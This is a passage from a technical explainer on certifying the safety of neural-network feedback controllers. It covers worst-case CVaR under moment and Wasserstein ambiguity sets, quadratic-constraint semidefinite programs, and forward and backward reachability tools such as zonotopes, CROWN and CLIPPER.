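worst-case CVaR_α(Z) = m + s·√((1 − α)/α).

The proof starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. It replaces the mean excess over t with the largest value that m and s allow, which Scarf derived in 1958, and then minimises over t. At α = 0.1 the bound is 3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the CVaR of a Gaussian. At α = 0.01 the figures are 9.9 and 2.7.

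The ten runs of the underwater vehicle have a mean loss of −0.63 metres and a standard deviation of 0.49. An engineer who knew only these two numbers would bound CVaR at α = 0.2 by −0.63 + 2 × 0.49 = 0.35, where the true value is 0.2. With this bound, the loop would pass the test CVaR ≤ 0 only when α is at least about 0.38, instead of 0.3. The best bound on the failure probability from the same two numbers is also 0.38. The two values match because the worst-case VaR over a moment ambiguity set equals the worst-case CVaR, so a bound on the first also bounds the second. According to the survey, Zymler and colleagues established this equality for linear, concave and quadratic losses.

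### Quadratic losses

Engineers more often know the moments of the state or the noise than those of the loss. Suppose that the loss is a quadratic function of the state x. It then has the form L(x) = vᵀHv, where v is x with a 1 appended and H is a symmetric matrix. The worst-case CVaR is

min over t and N of { t + Tr(ΩN)/α }, subject to N ⪰ 0 and N − H + tJ ⪰ 0.

Here Ω is the mean of vvᵀ, which μ and Σ determine. The matrix J has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. M ⪰ 0 means that vᵀMv is never negative. An optimisation problem with constraints of this kind is a semidefinite program, which is convex and which standard solvers can solve.

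The two constraints keep vᵀNv above both 0 and L(x) − t at every x, so it lies above the excess (L(x) − t)+. The mean of vᵀNv is Tr(ΩN) for every distribution in the ambiguity set. Any feasible t and N therefore give a valid upper bound on the CVaR, and the smallest such bound equals the worst-case CVaR. If the engineer has only an upper bound Ω′ on Ω (Ω′ − Ω ⪰ 0), the program with Ω′ in place of Ω still gives a valid bound.

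When only the mean and covariance are known, the worst-case CVaR can be much larger than the true CVaR. For example, if a state has two uncorrelated components, each with mean 0 and variance 1/4, and the loss is the squared distance from the origin, then the mean loss is 0.5 and the worst-case CVaR is 0.5/α. One distribution that attains this value spreads probability α evenly around a circle of squared radius 0.5/α and puts the rest at the origin. With the same mean and covariance, a Gaussian has a CVaR of 0.5(1 + ln(1/α)), and a uniform distribution on the unit disc has a CVaR of 1 − α/2.

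| α | Uniform on the disc | Gaussian | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.80 | 50 |

At α = 0.01, the region that an engineer can certify knowing only the mean and covariance has 18 times the area of the region for a Gaussian distribution. The distribution that gives the value of 50 puts 99% of its probability at the origin and the remaining 1% at a distance of about 7. Few ordinary disturbances are distributed this way, although a rare sensor fault might be.

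### Through the network

The output of a neural network is not a quadratic function of its input, so the program above does not apply to it directly. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Masako Kishida gets around this with quadratic constraints, which are quadratic inequalities that the input and output of each neuron always satisfy. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, had developed the underlying method for bounded inputs. The neurons in Kishida's experiments are ReLUs, which turn a weighted input z into y = max(0, z). The method combines three kinds of constraint:

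- On the input, the engineer chooses a quadratic loss whose worst-case CVaR is at most 0. In the example above, this could be the squared distance from the origin minus 0.5/α.
- Each ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz. Any two ReLUs i and j also satisfy (y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(z_j − z_i), because the function never decreases and never rises faster than its input. The solver adds these constraints together with weights of its own choosing, so that the total is never negative for values the network can produce.
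- On the output, the safety requirement becomes another quadratic loss, which may involve both the state and the network's output.

One matrix inequality joins them:

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

P represents the negative of the input loss, Q the weighted neuron constraints and S the output loss. All three act on the same vector, which contains the input, the outputs of all hidden neurons and a 1. The Q term is never negative for values the network can produce, so the output loss is at most the input loss for every x. CVaR is monotone, so under each distribution the CVaR of the output loss is at most that of the input loss. The worst-case CVaR of the output loss is therefore also at most 0.

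With a single ReLU one can check this by hand. Let the input loss be z² − r and the output loss y² − r, where r is at least the worst-case CVaR of z². Since y² = yz, the quantity 2(yz − y²) is always zero, and the solver may add it freely. The sum of the three terms is

(r − z²) + 2(yz − y²) + (y² − r) = −(z − y)²,

which is never positive. So y² − r ≤ z² − r in every outcome, and the bound carries over.

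Probability enters this argument only at the input. Kishida acknowledges that the theorem is essentially the one by Fazlyab and colleagues with a new proof. But the CVaR version rules out a common way of tightening the constraints. When the inputs lie in a bounded set, some neurons are always on or always off, and Fazlyab and colleagues use this to tighten the constraints on those neurons. A moment ambiguity set includes distributions that put some probability outside any given bounded set, and those outcomes belong to the tail that CVaR averages. The neuron constraints must therefore hold for every possible input, unless physical limits bound the state. Kishida recommends refining local activation bounds but doesn't mention this restriction.

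### The smallest safe ellipsoid for the next state

For a linear plant, the next state is x⁺ = Ax + Bf(x), where f is the network. Kishida looks for the smallest ellipsoid, defined by a matrix G, such that the worst-case CVaR of x⁺ᵀGx⁺ − 1 is at most 0. Maximising the determinant of G minimises the ellipsoid's volume, and the search is a single convex program.

The paper's program has no solution when α < 0.5, because it keeps the input loss fixed at the squared distance minus 0.5/α. At x = 0 this input loss equals −0.5/α, which is less than −1. The output loss is never below −1, so the output loss cannot stay below the input loss there. Letting the solver multiply the input loss by a number τ ≥ 0 corrects this. CVaR scales with the loss, so the scaled loss still has a CVaR of at most 0.

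The experiment covers one step of a plant with two state variables. The network has 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output, and imitates the stabilising linear controller u = −x₁ + 2x₂. Kishida computed ellipsoids for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and plotted random samples from uniform, Gaussian and Student's t distributions with the same mean and covariance. Some samples from the heavy-tailed t distribution fell outside the ellipsoids. The certificate allows this because it limits a tail average, not the most extreme outcome.

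#### The older confidence ellipsoids

The ellipsoids were identical to those from an earlier method, presented by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. That method starts with an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p. For n state variables with known mean μ and covariance Σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives the ellipsoid (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p). The method then computes a second ellipsoid that contains the network's output whenever the input lies in the first.

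Kishida proves a lemma that explains the match. If the mean is zero and the input ellipsoid has the shape of Σ, the worst-case CVaR of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is n/α, so the two input ellipsoids coincide when α = 1 − p. Both bounds equal the mean of xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is n, divided by the tail probability, and the same kind of distribution is the worst case for both.

For ellipsoids of this shape, CVaR therefore gives a stronger guarantee about the same set. The older certificate bounds only the probability of leaving the ellipsoid, while the CVaR certificate also bounds the average of x⁺ᵀGx⁺ over the worst fraction α of cases. The CVaR bound requires neuron constraints that hold for every input. The older method may find a smaller output ellipsoid by using tighter constraints that are valid only inside the input ellipsoid, but those constraints support only the probability bound.

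CVaR can also give a smaller safe distance when the unsafe set has a flat boundary, so that the loss is linear in the state. With n state variables, an ellipsoid with the shape of Σ extends √(n/α) standard deviations from the mean in every direction. For α = 0.1, this is 4.5 with two state variables and 7.7 with six. The direct formula gives √((1 − α)/α), which is 3 for the same α in any dimension. To keep this advantage in a network certificate, the solver has to choose the input loss. The problem remains convex, because the requirement that the input loss have a worst-case CVaR of at most 0 can be included in the same semidefinite program. Kishida notes that P is typically fixed in practice, which loses the advantage.

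### The digit classifier

Kishida also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which classifies 98% of test images correctly. It assigns an image to the class c with the highest score f_c. A safe classifier should keep f_i − f_c negative for every other class i, so the worst-case CVaR of f_i − f_c should be at most 0. The paper reverses the difference to f_c − f_i, which would require the correct class to score no higher than the others.

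The matrix S for this experiment has a second problem. It uses a form that is meant for input sets and multiplies pairs of score differences. For a correctly classified image, all the differences have the same sign, so their products are positive and their weighted sum violates the printed requirement that it be at most 0. Fazlyab and colleagues give the appropriate form for outputs, with one linear condition for each competing class.

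The reported results are therefore sample statistics, not certified bounds. Kishida drew inputs from six distributions, each with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest other score, and the last column gives its average over the worst 20% of samples.

| Input distribution | Mean margin | Correctly classified | Average margin, worst 20% |
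|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Gaussian | 7.116 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

The tail margin is negative only under the t distribution, where the CVaR of the loss is +0.092. The classifier would appear safe under that distribution if judged by the mean margin alone.

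Even with the signs corrected, one condition per competing class would not guarantee a nonnegative tail margin, because the table uses the strongest competitor for each image. The CVaR of the largest of several losses can be positive even when each loss has a CVaR of at most 0. Suppose two losses each equal +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, and are never +1 together. At α = 0.2, each has a CVaR of 0, but the larger of the two has a CVaR of 1. The same problem arises when a car must avoid walls on both sides. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric* (2021) handles several requirements by giving each loss a positive weight and limiting the worst-case CVaR of the largest weighted loss.

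### From one step to many

The engineer cannot simply reapply the moment formula at the second step, because it needs the mean and covariance of the next state. If the controller were exactly linear, these would follow from μ and Σ whatever the distribution. With a ReLU, they can also depend on other features of the distribution. For example, suppose z has mean 0 and variance 1. If z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean of max(0, z) is 0.5. If z is +10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each and otherwise 0, the mean is 0.05. The engineer must therefore bound the next state's moments before using them, and each bound enlarges the ambiguity set.

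One can instead carry the ellipsoid forward. The loss that defines it has a worst-case CVaR of at most 0, so it can serve as the input loss for the next step, where monotonicity applies again. If fresh noise enters at each step, one can define a separate loss for the noise and use subadditivity to bound the worst-case CVaR of the sum. Kishida does not try this. Fazlyab and colleagues propagated bounded sets in an equivalent way for four steps of a two-state plant whose controller had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and *Reach-SDP* (2020) developed semidefinite set propagation for linear plants with neural controllers. The over-approximation tends to grow with each step. This approach also bounds the CVaR at each step separately, while the CVaR of the largest loss over a run can be higher. Some barrier certificates, which use a function of the state to show that the state stays out of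 the unsafe set, avoid propagating sets by including worst-case CVaR in a condition on each step.

In Kishida's plant, checking only the first step would miss the most dangerous part of the run. With the exact linear controller, the loop is stable, but the mean squared distance from the origin would rise from 0.5 to 1.4 after one step and to 3.2 after three before it began to fall.

### How the matrix grows

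The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one extra row. That is 6 rows for the small controller, 97 for the digit classifier and 425 for a network with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons. Constraints on single neurons add weights in proportion to the number of neurons, but constraints on pairs add one weight per pair, or 73,536 weights in the largest network.

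Fazlyab and colleagues measured the effect on random ReLU networks with bounded inputs. Their average solution time rose from 0.8 seconds for one hidden layer to 165 seconds for five. The bound on the largest output was about 5% too high for one layer and 24% too high for two. They had no exact value to compare with for deeper networks. A much faster method based on linear programming gave bounds 14 times as large at five layers.

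More recent constraints are tighter but still slow. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) fits quadratic constraints to the tanh activation function and proves them valid for neuron inputs between −20 and 20. For networks with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, bounding two outputs with these constraints took 378 seconds on average. Standard quadratic constraints took 17.6 seconds and gave intervals 84% wider, while CORA, a tool that propagates sets directly, took 0.12 seconds and gave intervals 29% wider. These times are for one pass through the network, and a closed loop needs a pass at every step. A CVaR certificate for unbounded inputs would also need tanh constraints that hold beyond ±20.

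### Wasserstein ambiguity sets

A moment ambiguity set is built using only the mean and covariance of the data. A Wasserstein ambiguity set uses the full estimated distribution, such as the one formed by the recorded samples, and contains every distribution within a chosen distance r of it. The type-2 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

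*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Al Taha and Bitar, 2026) gives the exact worst-case CVaR of a quadratic loss over such a set. For the squared distance from the origin, the formula reduces to (√C + r/√α)², where C is the CVaR under the estimated distribution. For the Gaussian of the earlier example and r = 0.1, a fifth of each component's standard deviation, the bound is 2.6 at α = 0.1 and 7.2 at α = 0.01, compared with 5 and 50 for the moment set. The bound still grows like 1/α when α is small, because an adversary can use the whole allowance r to move the worst fraction α of cases, but the coefficient of 1/α is r² instead of the full variance.

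The certificate holds only if the true distribution lies within r of the estimate. Al Taha and Bitar suggest choosing r by cross-validation, which tunes performance but does not establish that the set contains the true distribution. In their test, they forecast electricity prices for July 2013 from May and June data, and July had higher price spikes than those months. At every radius they tried, a forecaster that minimised worst-case CVaR at α = 0.01 had a lower CVaR of squared error on the July data than one that minimised the worst-case mean. Increasing r from near zero at first improved both.

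If the moments are estimated, the bound must also allow for estimation error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* covers the case where the mean and covariance may lie up to a distance r from their estimates, measured by the Gelbrich distance, which is a lower bound on the type-2 Wasserstein distance. For a linear loss with a coefficient vector of length 1, allowing for this error adds r/√α to the worst-case CVaR, or about 3.2r at α = 0.1.

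Over several steps, both kinds of set must be propagated through the dynamics. *SDP Synthesis of Distributionally Robust Backward Reachable Trees for Probabilistic Planning* (2024) propagates the covariance and an ellipsoid of possible means. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) propagates Wasserstein sets through nonlinear dynamics. At each step, it adds the noise radius to the state radius and multiplies the sum by a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. It then adds the error from compressing the estimated distribution to fewer points. For Kishida's plant with the exact linear controller, the constant is about 2.34, so ten steps would multiply the initial radius by about 5,000, although the distance between two noise-free runs of that loop never grows by more than a factor of 3.6.

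## Computing all the states a loop can reach

Reachability analysis first computes, without using probabilities, an over-approximation of the states the loop can reach at each step. It then checks whether any of these sets overlaps the unsafe set. The worst loss over the computed sets is also an upper bound on CVaR.

### Forward reachability

Forward analysis follows the loop in its natural order:

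1. Bound the controller's output over the current set of states.
2. Bound the next state, using the current set, those outputs and the admitted disturbances.
3. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set.
4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the horizon.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that this procedure is sound. If the current set contains every reachable state and the bounds include every possible successor, the next set also contains every reachable state. Its method returns "proven" if the sets establish the requirement and "unknown" otherwise.

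These sets describe a plant that moves in discrete steps. Covering a continuous plant also requires bounding the discretisation error and enclosing the motion between steps.

### Why the sets grow

Consider a plant x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals puts x⁺ between −1.5 and 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, but at x = 1 the controller outputs −0.5. Adding the intervals loses the dependence of u on x, so the computed set widens by a factor of 1.5 per step. After ten steps, it is about 58 times its original width, while the true set has shrunk to about a thousandth of that original width.

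*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the general rule for linear systems: each step multiplies the exact state by a matrix A, but multiplies the interval widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values. Stabilising feedback often depends on negative entries in A, which amplify the widths once they are made positive. In Revol's example, the output of a stable filter settles around 14, but its computed interval grows from 0.1 wide at the first step to 117 at the tenth and about 10³³ at the hundredth.

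Rotation causes a similar problem. If a square turns by 45 degrees and the tool draws a new upright box around it, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. Each later turn starts from the enlarged box, so after ten turns the box is 32 times as wide as the square, which has not changed size. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it matters for any vehicle that changes heading. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) also treats this example and avoids the growth by covering the turning square with many small boxes, but reports that keeping the same accuracy takes more and more boxes as time goes on.

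### What different representations keep

Some methods divide the whole state space into a grid. The best known is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes a value for each grid point. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while the computation for many set-propagation methods grows polynomially. Set-propagation methods differ mainly in how they describe a set.

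| Representation | What it keeps | Where it loses accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The range of each variable | Wherever variables depend on each other |
| Zonotope | Linear links between variables | Any nonlinear function |
| Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial links, including curved sets | Functions that are not polynomials |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the initial state, plus an error interval | Terms above the chosen degree |
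| Mixed-integer encoding | The on or off setting of each ReLU | Curved plant dynamics |
| Linear bounds | One linear function below and one above | Neurons that may be on or off |

A zonotope is the set of all points c + a₁g₁ + … + aₖgₖ, where c is the centre, the gᵢ are fixed vectors called generators, and each aᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. Rotating the square rotates its generators, so there is no wrapping. In the feedback example, x = a and u = −0.5a share the factor a, so their sum is exactly 0.5a. A ReLU that may be on or off is not linear over the set, so the tool approximates it with a linear function and adds a generator to cover the error. As generators accumulate, the tool merges some of them, which loses some of the links between variables.

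Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors. For example, the points (a, a²) form an arc of a parabola, and any zonotope that contains this arc also contains points off the curve. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes can be computed exactly, so a polynomial plant causes no error until the tool must drop terms to keep the set manageable.

Taylor models suit plants that move continuously between control updates. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's command at each update, then uses a Taylor model to follow the plant while the command stays constant. It treats the command as an extra state variable with zero rate of change, so the network and plant analyses can share one representation.

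#### Where Taylor expansions fail

Many controllers contain sigmoid functions, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid is smooth for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the complex values x = ±iπ, so a Taylor expansion around 0 converges only for |x| < π. Xie and Alanwar compared approximations on the interval from −4 to 4. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10 was off by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Raising the degree made the error larger. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function over the whole interval instead of around one point, had an error of at most 0.00044.

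They prove that at high degrees the Taylor method cannot certify intervals whose half-width exceeds the distance from the centre to the nearest such singularity. The Chebyshev method has no such limit, but the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width. The difference matters most for controllers that switch between modes using a steep sigmoid σ(x/τ). For these, the Taylor limit is smallest, at πτ, when the set is centred on the switching point. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials inside ordinary polynomial zonotopes, and report loops for which the answer changes from "unknown" to "proven". Replacing Taylor with Chebyshev polynomials makes no difference for polynomial dynamics, and for sines and cosines it widens the certifiable intervals by at most a factor of two.

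#### Mixed-integer encodings

A mixed-integer encoding describes one step of the loop as an optimisation problem. Each ReLU that may be on or off gets a variable that is either 0 or 1. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, so the encoding represents the network exactly. Piecewise-linear functions enclose the curved parts of the plant from below and above. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each variable of the next state. The method is precise, but solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables.

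Tools also differ in how they join the network to the plant. According to *Closing the Loop*, CORA and POLAR use the same set representation for both. CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the two parts separately, which lets them handle larger networks but requires them to translate between representations. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly put both parts into one mixed-integer problem.

### Linear bounds through the network

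CROWN and its relatives bound a network's output by two linear functions of its input. A small network for the feedback example shows how. The controller

u = −0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x)

equals −0.5x, but the tool sees only two ReLU neurons. For x between −1 and 1, either neuron may be on or off. The line (1 + x)/2 lies above max(0, x), and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. (This α is a slope, not the tail fraction.) Likewise, (1 − x)/2 lies above max(0, −x).

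An upper bound on u needs the lower line for the neuron with a negative weight and the upper line for the neuron with a positive weight. Adding x to the result gives

x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

Over the whole interval, this bound is at most 1 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 0.5 and 0.5 for α = 1. The last value is exact, whereas plain intervals gave 1.5. The bound is tighter because the tool keeps u as a function of x, so part of the feedback cancels when the tool adds x.

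In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works back layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a bound that is linear in the network's input. Similar pairs of lines bound functions such as tanh. A variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

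### One step at a time or several together

The simplest way to cover a horizon is to compute a box after each step and start the next step from it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calls this concrete analysis and points out that the error of each box compounds. Symbolic analysis keeps the equations for several steps and computes a box only at the end. For the turning square, ten turns of 45 degrees combine into one turn of 450 degrees, and a box drawn after that turn is exactly as wide as the original square.

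The same approach works for Revol's filter. Revol compares methods, including one that computes only every k-th state directly, with k large enough that the widths no longer grow under |Aᵏ|. For this filter, the smallest such k is 10.

With a neural controller, the equations for several steps contain several copies of the network, so they take longer to solve. Rober and colleagues therefore suggest taking a given number of concrete steps and then computing one symbolic set across them. Symbolic analysis depends on the concrete sets because a linear bound on a neuron or a plant equation is valid only over a stated range, and the tool usually gets the ranges for later steps from a concrete pass. If that pass produces very wide ranges, the symbolic bounds will be loose too.

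### Branch-and-bound

Some bounds stay loose whatever slopes the tool chooses. Double both weights in the small network, so that u = −x and the next state is always 0. The upper bound becomes

x⁺ ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5,

and its largest value over the interval is never below 0.5. Splitting the interval at 0 solves the problem. For x ≥ 0 the neuron max(0, x) simply returns x and the other returns 0. The network is linear there, so the bound is exact and the next state is 0. The same holds for x ≤ 0.

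Branch-and-bound automates such splits. The tool keeps a list of subproblems and bounds each one. It removes a subproblem if the bound proves the requirement, and stops if it finds a real counterexample. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing a particular ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. An ordinary linear bound treats each neuron independently and cannot make full use of a fixed ReLU setting, so β-CROWN adds the setting to the bound as a penalty with an adjustable weight.

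The number of subproblems can double with every round of splits, so the order of the splits matters. A simple rule is to split the widest input, but it is better to estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose accordingly. A graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

### Splitting the unrolled loop

These methods were first built for networks in isolation. In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* extended them to the whole loop with the algorithm CLIPPER. CLIPPER unrolls the loop in time, so a horizon of T steps becomes one graph with T copies of the controller and the plant, joined by the intermediate states. To propagate linear bounds through this graph, it needs a pair of linear functions for each plant equation as well as for each neuron.

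CLIPPER bounds the plant equation with planes, which it computes from a grid of states with a lower and an upper value at each grid point. Surfaces interpolated between these values enclose the plant equation. CLIPPER chooses a slope for the lower plane, then lowers the plane until it is no higher than the lower value at any grid point. The lower surface is linear between neighbouring grid points, so the plane lies below it everywhere else too. CLIPPER raises an upper plane above the upper surface in the same way. Every slope gives a sound bound, so CLIPPER can optimise the slope, as α-CROWN does. One plane can bound a whole term, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. On a model car, bounding the parts of such terms separately gave reachable sets about 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long.

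CLIPPER can then split on the input of a neuron, for instance by restricting it to the values at which a ReLU is on. It can also split on an intermediate state, for example by separating runs in which the car's heading at step 15 is above a certain value from those in which it is below. A state split tightens every plant equation that uses the heading at that step and narrows the controller's input. Splits on the plant's grid lines work best, because elsewhere CLIPPER has to round the two ranges outward, which makes them overlap.

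CLIPPER uses one score to choose which neuron or state to split. It propagates the bound backwards through the graph and computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each node. The size of the gradient is an estimate of how much splitting that node would help. A poor estimate affects only the computing time and the tightness of the result, because soundness requires only that every run in the original problem belongs to at least one of the two parts created by the split.

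After CLIPPER splits a state, it recomputes the ranges at all later steps for each part separately, because the tighter ranges hold only for runs that pass through that part. With 96 subproblems, splitting intermediate states as well as initial ones made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test systems.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes the states from which the loop can enter it. The loop is safe over the horizon if no initial state is among them. Rober and colleagues illustrate its advantage over forward analysis with a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so forward analysis reports a possible collision. The backward sets do not intersect the initial set, so backward analysis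 shows that the robot is safe.

A tool cannot simply run the network in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any negative input and the weight matrices generally have no inverse. Rober and colleagues first ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted command would lead to the unsafe set. They then use ordinary forward tools to bound the network's output over this box, and discard states from which no command within those bounds would lead to the unsafe set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of refinement for nonlinear plants, using each smaller box to get tighter bounds for the next round.

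When disturbances act on the loop, the analysis has to distinguish states that may reach a target (under some disturbance) from states that must reach it (under every disturbance). A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set. A proof that the loop reaches its goal needs an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal, because one wrongly included state would invalidate the proof.

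Akinwande and colleagues also combine the two directions, computing forward sets for most of the horizon and backward sets for the remaining steps. The loop is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last forward set also avoids all the backward sets. Forward errors then build up over fewer steps. Backward steps usually take more computation, so in their tests at least three quarters of the steps are forward.

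#### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network has memory, so its output depends on earlier states as well as the current one. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses such controllers with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose factors must satisfy linear equations and some of whose factors can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU that may be on or off adds one two-valued factor, four continuous factors and three equations, and the resulting set is exact.

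Zhang and Xu compute the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state t steps later. Restricting the first state in each pair to the initial set gives the forward reachable states, and restricting the second to the unsafe set gives the states that lead to it in t steps. To limit the computation, the engineer caps the number of two-valued factors. The method keeps the exact ReLU graph for the neurons where a linear approximation would be least accurate, and for the others it replaces the graph with a triangle that contains it. Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger.

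This method models the plant with a trained recurrent network that approximates the real equations. The reachable sets are exact for that network, so a certificate for the original plant would also have to cover the approximation error.

### From reachable sets to tail risk

Suppose the disturbances are bounded, and let z̄ be the largest loss at any state in the computed sets. Every run then has a loss of at most z̄, so CVaR_α(Z) ≤ z̄ for every α. This bound requires no probabilities, but it is often loose because it treats every outcome in the tail as if it were the worst one. If the ten runs of the underwater vehicle were all that could happen, even a perfect reachability tool would return z̄ = +0.5 metres. The loop passes at α = 0.4, where its true CVaR is −0.15 metres, but the bound is too loose to prove that it passes. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using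 Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) defines the set of safe starting states by a limit on CVaR, and this set shrinks as α falls.

If the distribution of the initial state is known, an engineer can tighten the bound by dividing the initial set into cells and bounding the worst loss in each. Because CVaR is monotone, the CVaR of these cell bounds is at least the true CVaR. Suppose ten equally likely cells have the same worst losses as the ten runs, and the tool overestimates each by 0.1 metres. The bound at α = 0.2 is then 0.3 metres, compared with 0.6 metres for the whole initial set. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, but only the cells that contribute to the tail need tight bounds.

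#### Cutting off unbounded noise

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a reachability tool needs a cut-off. Let p be an upper bound on the probability that the noise exceeds the cut-off at any step of the run, and let z̄ be the worst loss when it does not. If p ≤ α, the VaR is at most z̄. Bounding CVaR also requires a limit on the loss in the remaining cases. If no loss can exceed b, then

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ z̄ + (p/α)·(b − z̄).

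For example, suppose the horizon is 100 steps, with one noise value per step and a cut-off at 4 standard deviations. The noise exceeds the cut-off with probability 0.000063 at each step, so p is at most 0.0063. If z̄ = −0.2 metres and b = 3 metres, the correction at α = 0.1 is about 0.203, and the loop narrowly fails the test CVaR ≤ 0. At α = 0.01 the correction is ten times as large. Moving the cut-off to 5 standard deviations reduces the correction to 0.002 at α = 0.1 and 0.018 at α = 0.01, but the tool must then allow for noise a quarter larger, which raises z̄.

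Without a limit b, the truncated analysis bounds CVaR only if the engineer can bound the mean excess over z̄ some other way. For example, *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) proves safety for Gaussian noise truncated at a chosen number of standard deviations. Applying that result to untruncated Gaussian noise requires the extra term.

For several independent noise variables of equal variance, the smallest cut-off region with a given probability is a ball. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) calculates that in five dimensions, a box with the same probability has about six times the volume.

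An engineer who does not know the noise distribution can estimate the cut-off from data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds high-confidence bounds on sensor noise for different regions of the state space and passes them to an ordinary reachability tool. When a reachable set touches several regions, the method splits it into branches and merges them again when they overlap. The reachable sets hold only with the confidence of the noise bounds, so a CVaR certificate also has to account for the chance that those bounds fail.

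For linear plants, one can avoid the cut-off. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) computes sets that contain the state with a stated probability even when the noise is unbounded. The method assumes that the tails of the noise fall at least at a given rate, and its sets can be smaller than those based on the covariance alone. The same kind of assumption also bounds CVaR. If a loss has mean m and sub-Gaussian tails with parameter s, its CVaR is at most m + s·√(2 ln(1/α)). For a Gaussian loss, where s is the standard deviation, this bound is 3.0 standard deviations above the mean at α = 0.01, compared with 9.9 when only the mean and variance are known. Like the moment bounds, this formula covers the loss at one step, not the largest loss over a run.

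## Size and accuracy limits of reachability tools

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, tests reachability tools on shared tasks. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on 12 tasks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four on the same tasks and server. The returning tools settled almost exactly the same tasks in both years, and the main change was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

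The tasks are small. The plants, which include pendulums, cars, a simplified airplane and a quadrotor, have 2 to 12 state variables. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Most horizons are 10 to 50 control steps. The exception is a cart that balances a pole, which runs for 500 steps because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds.

### Results in continuous time

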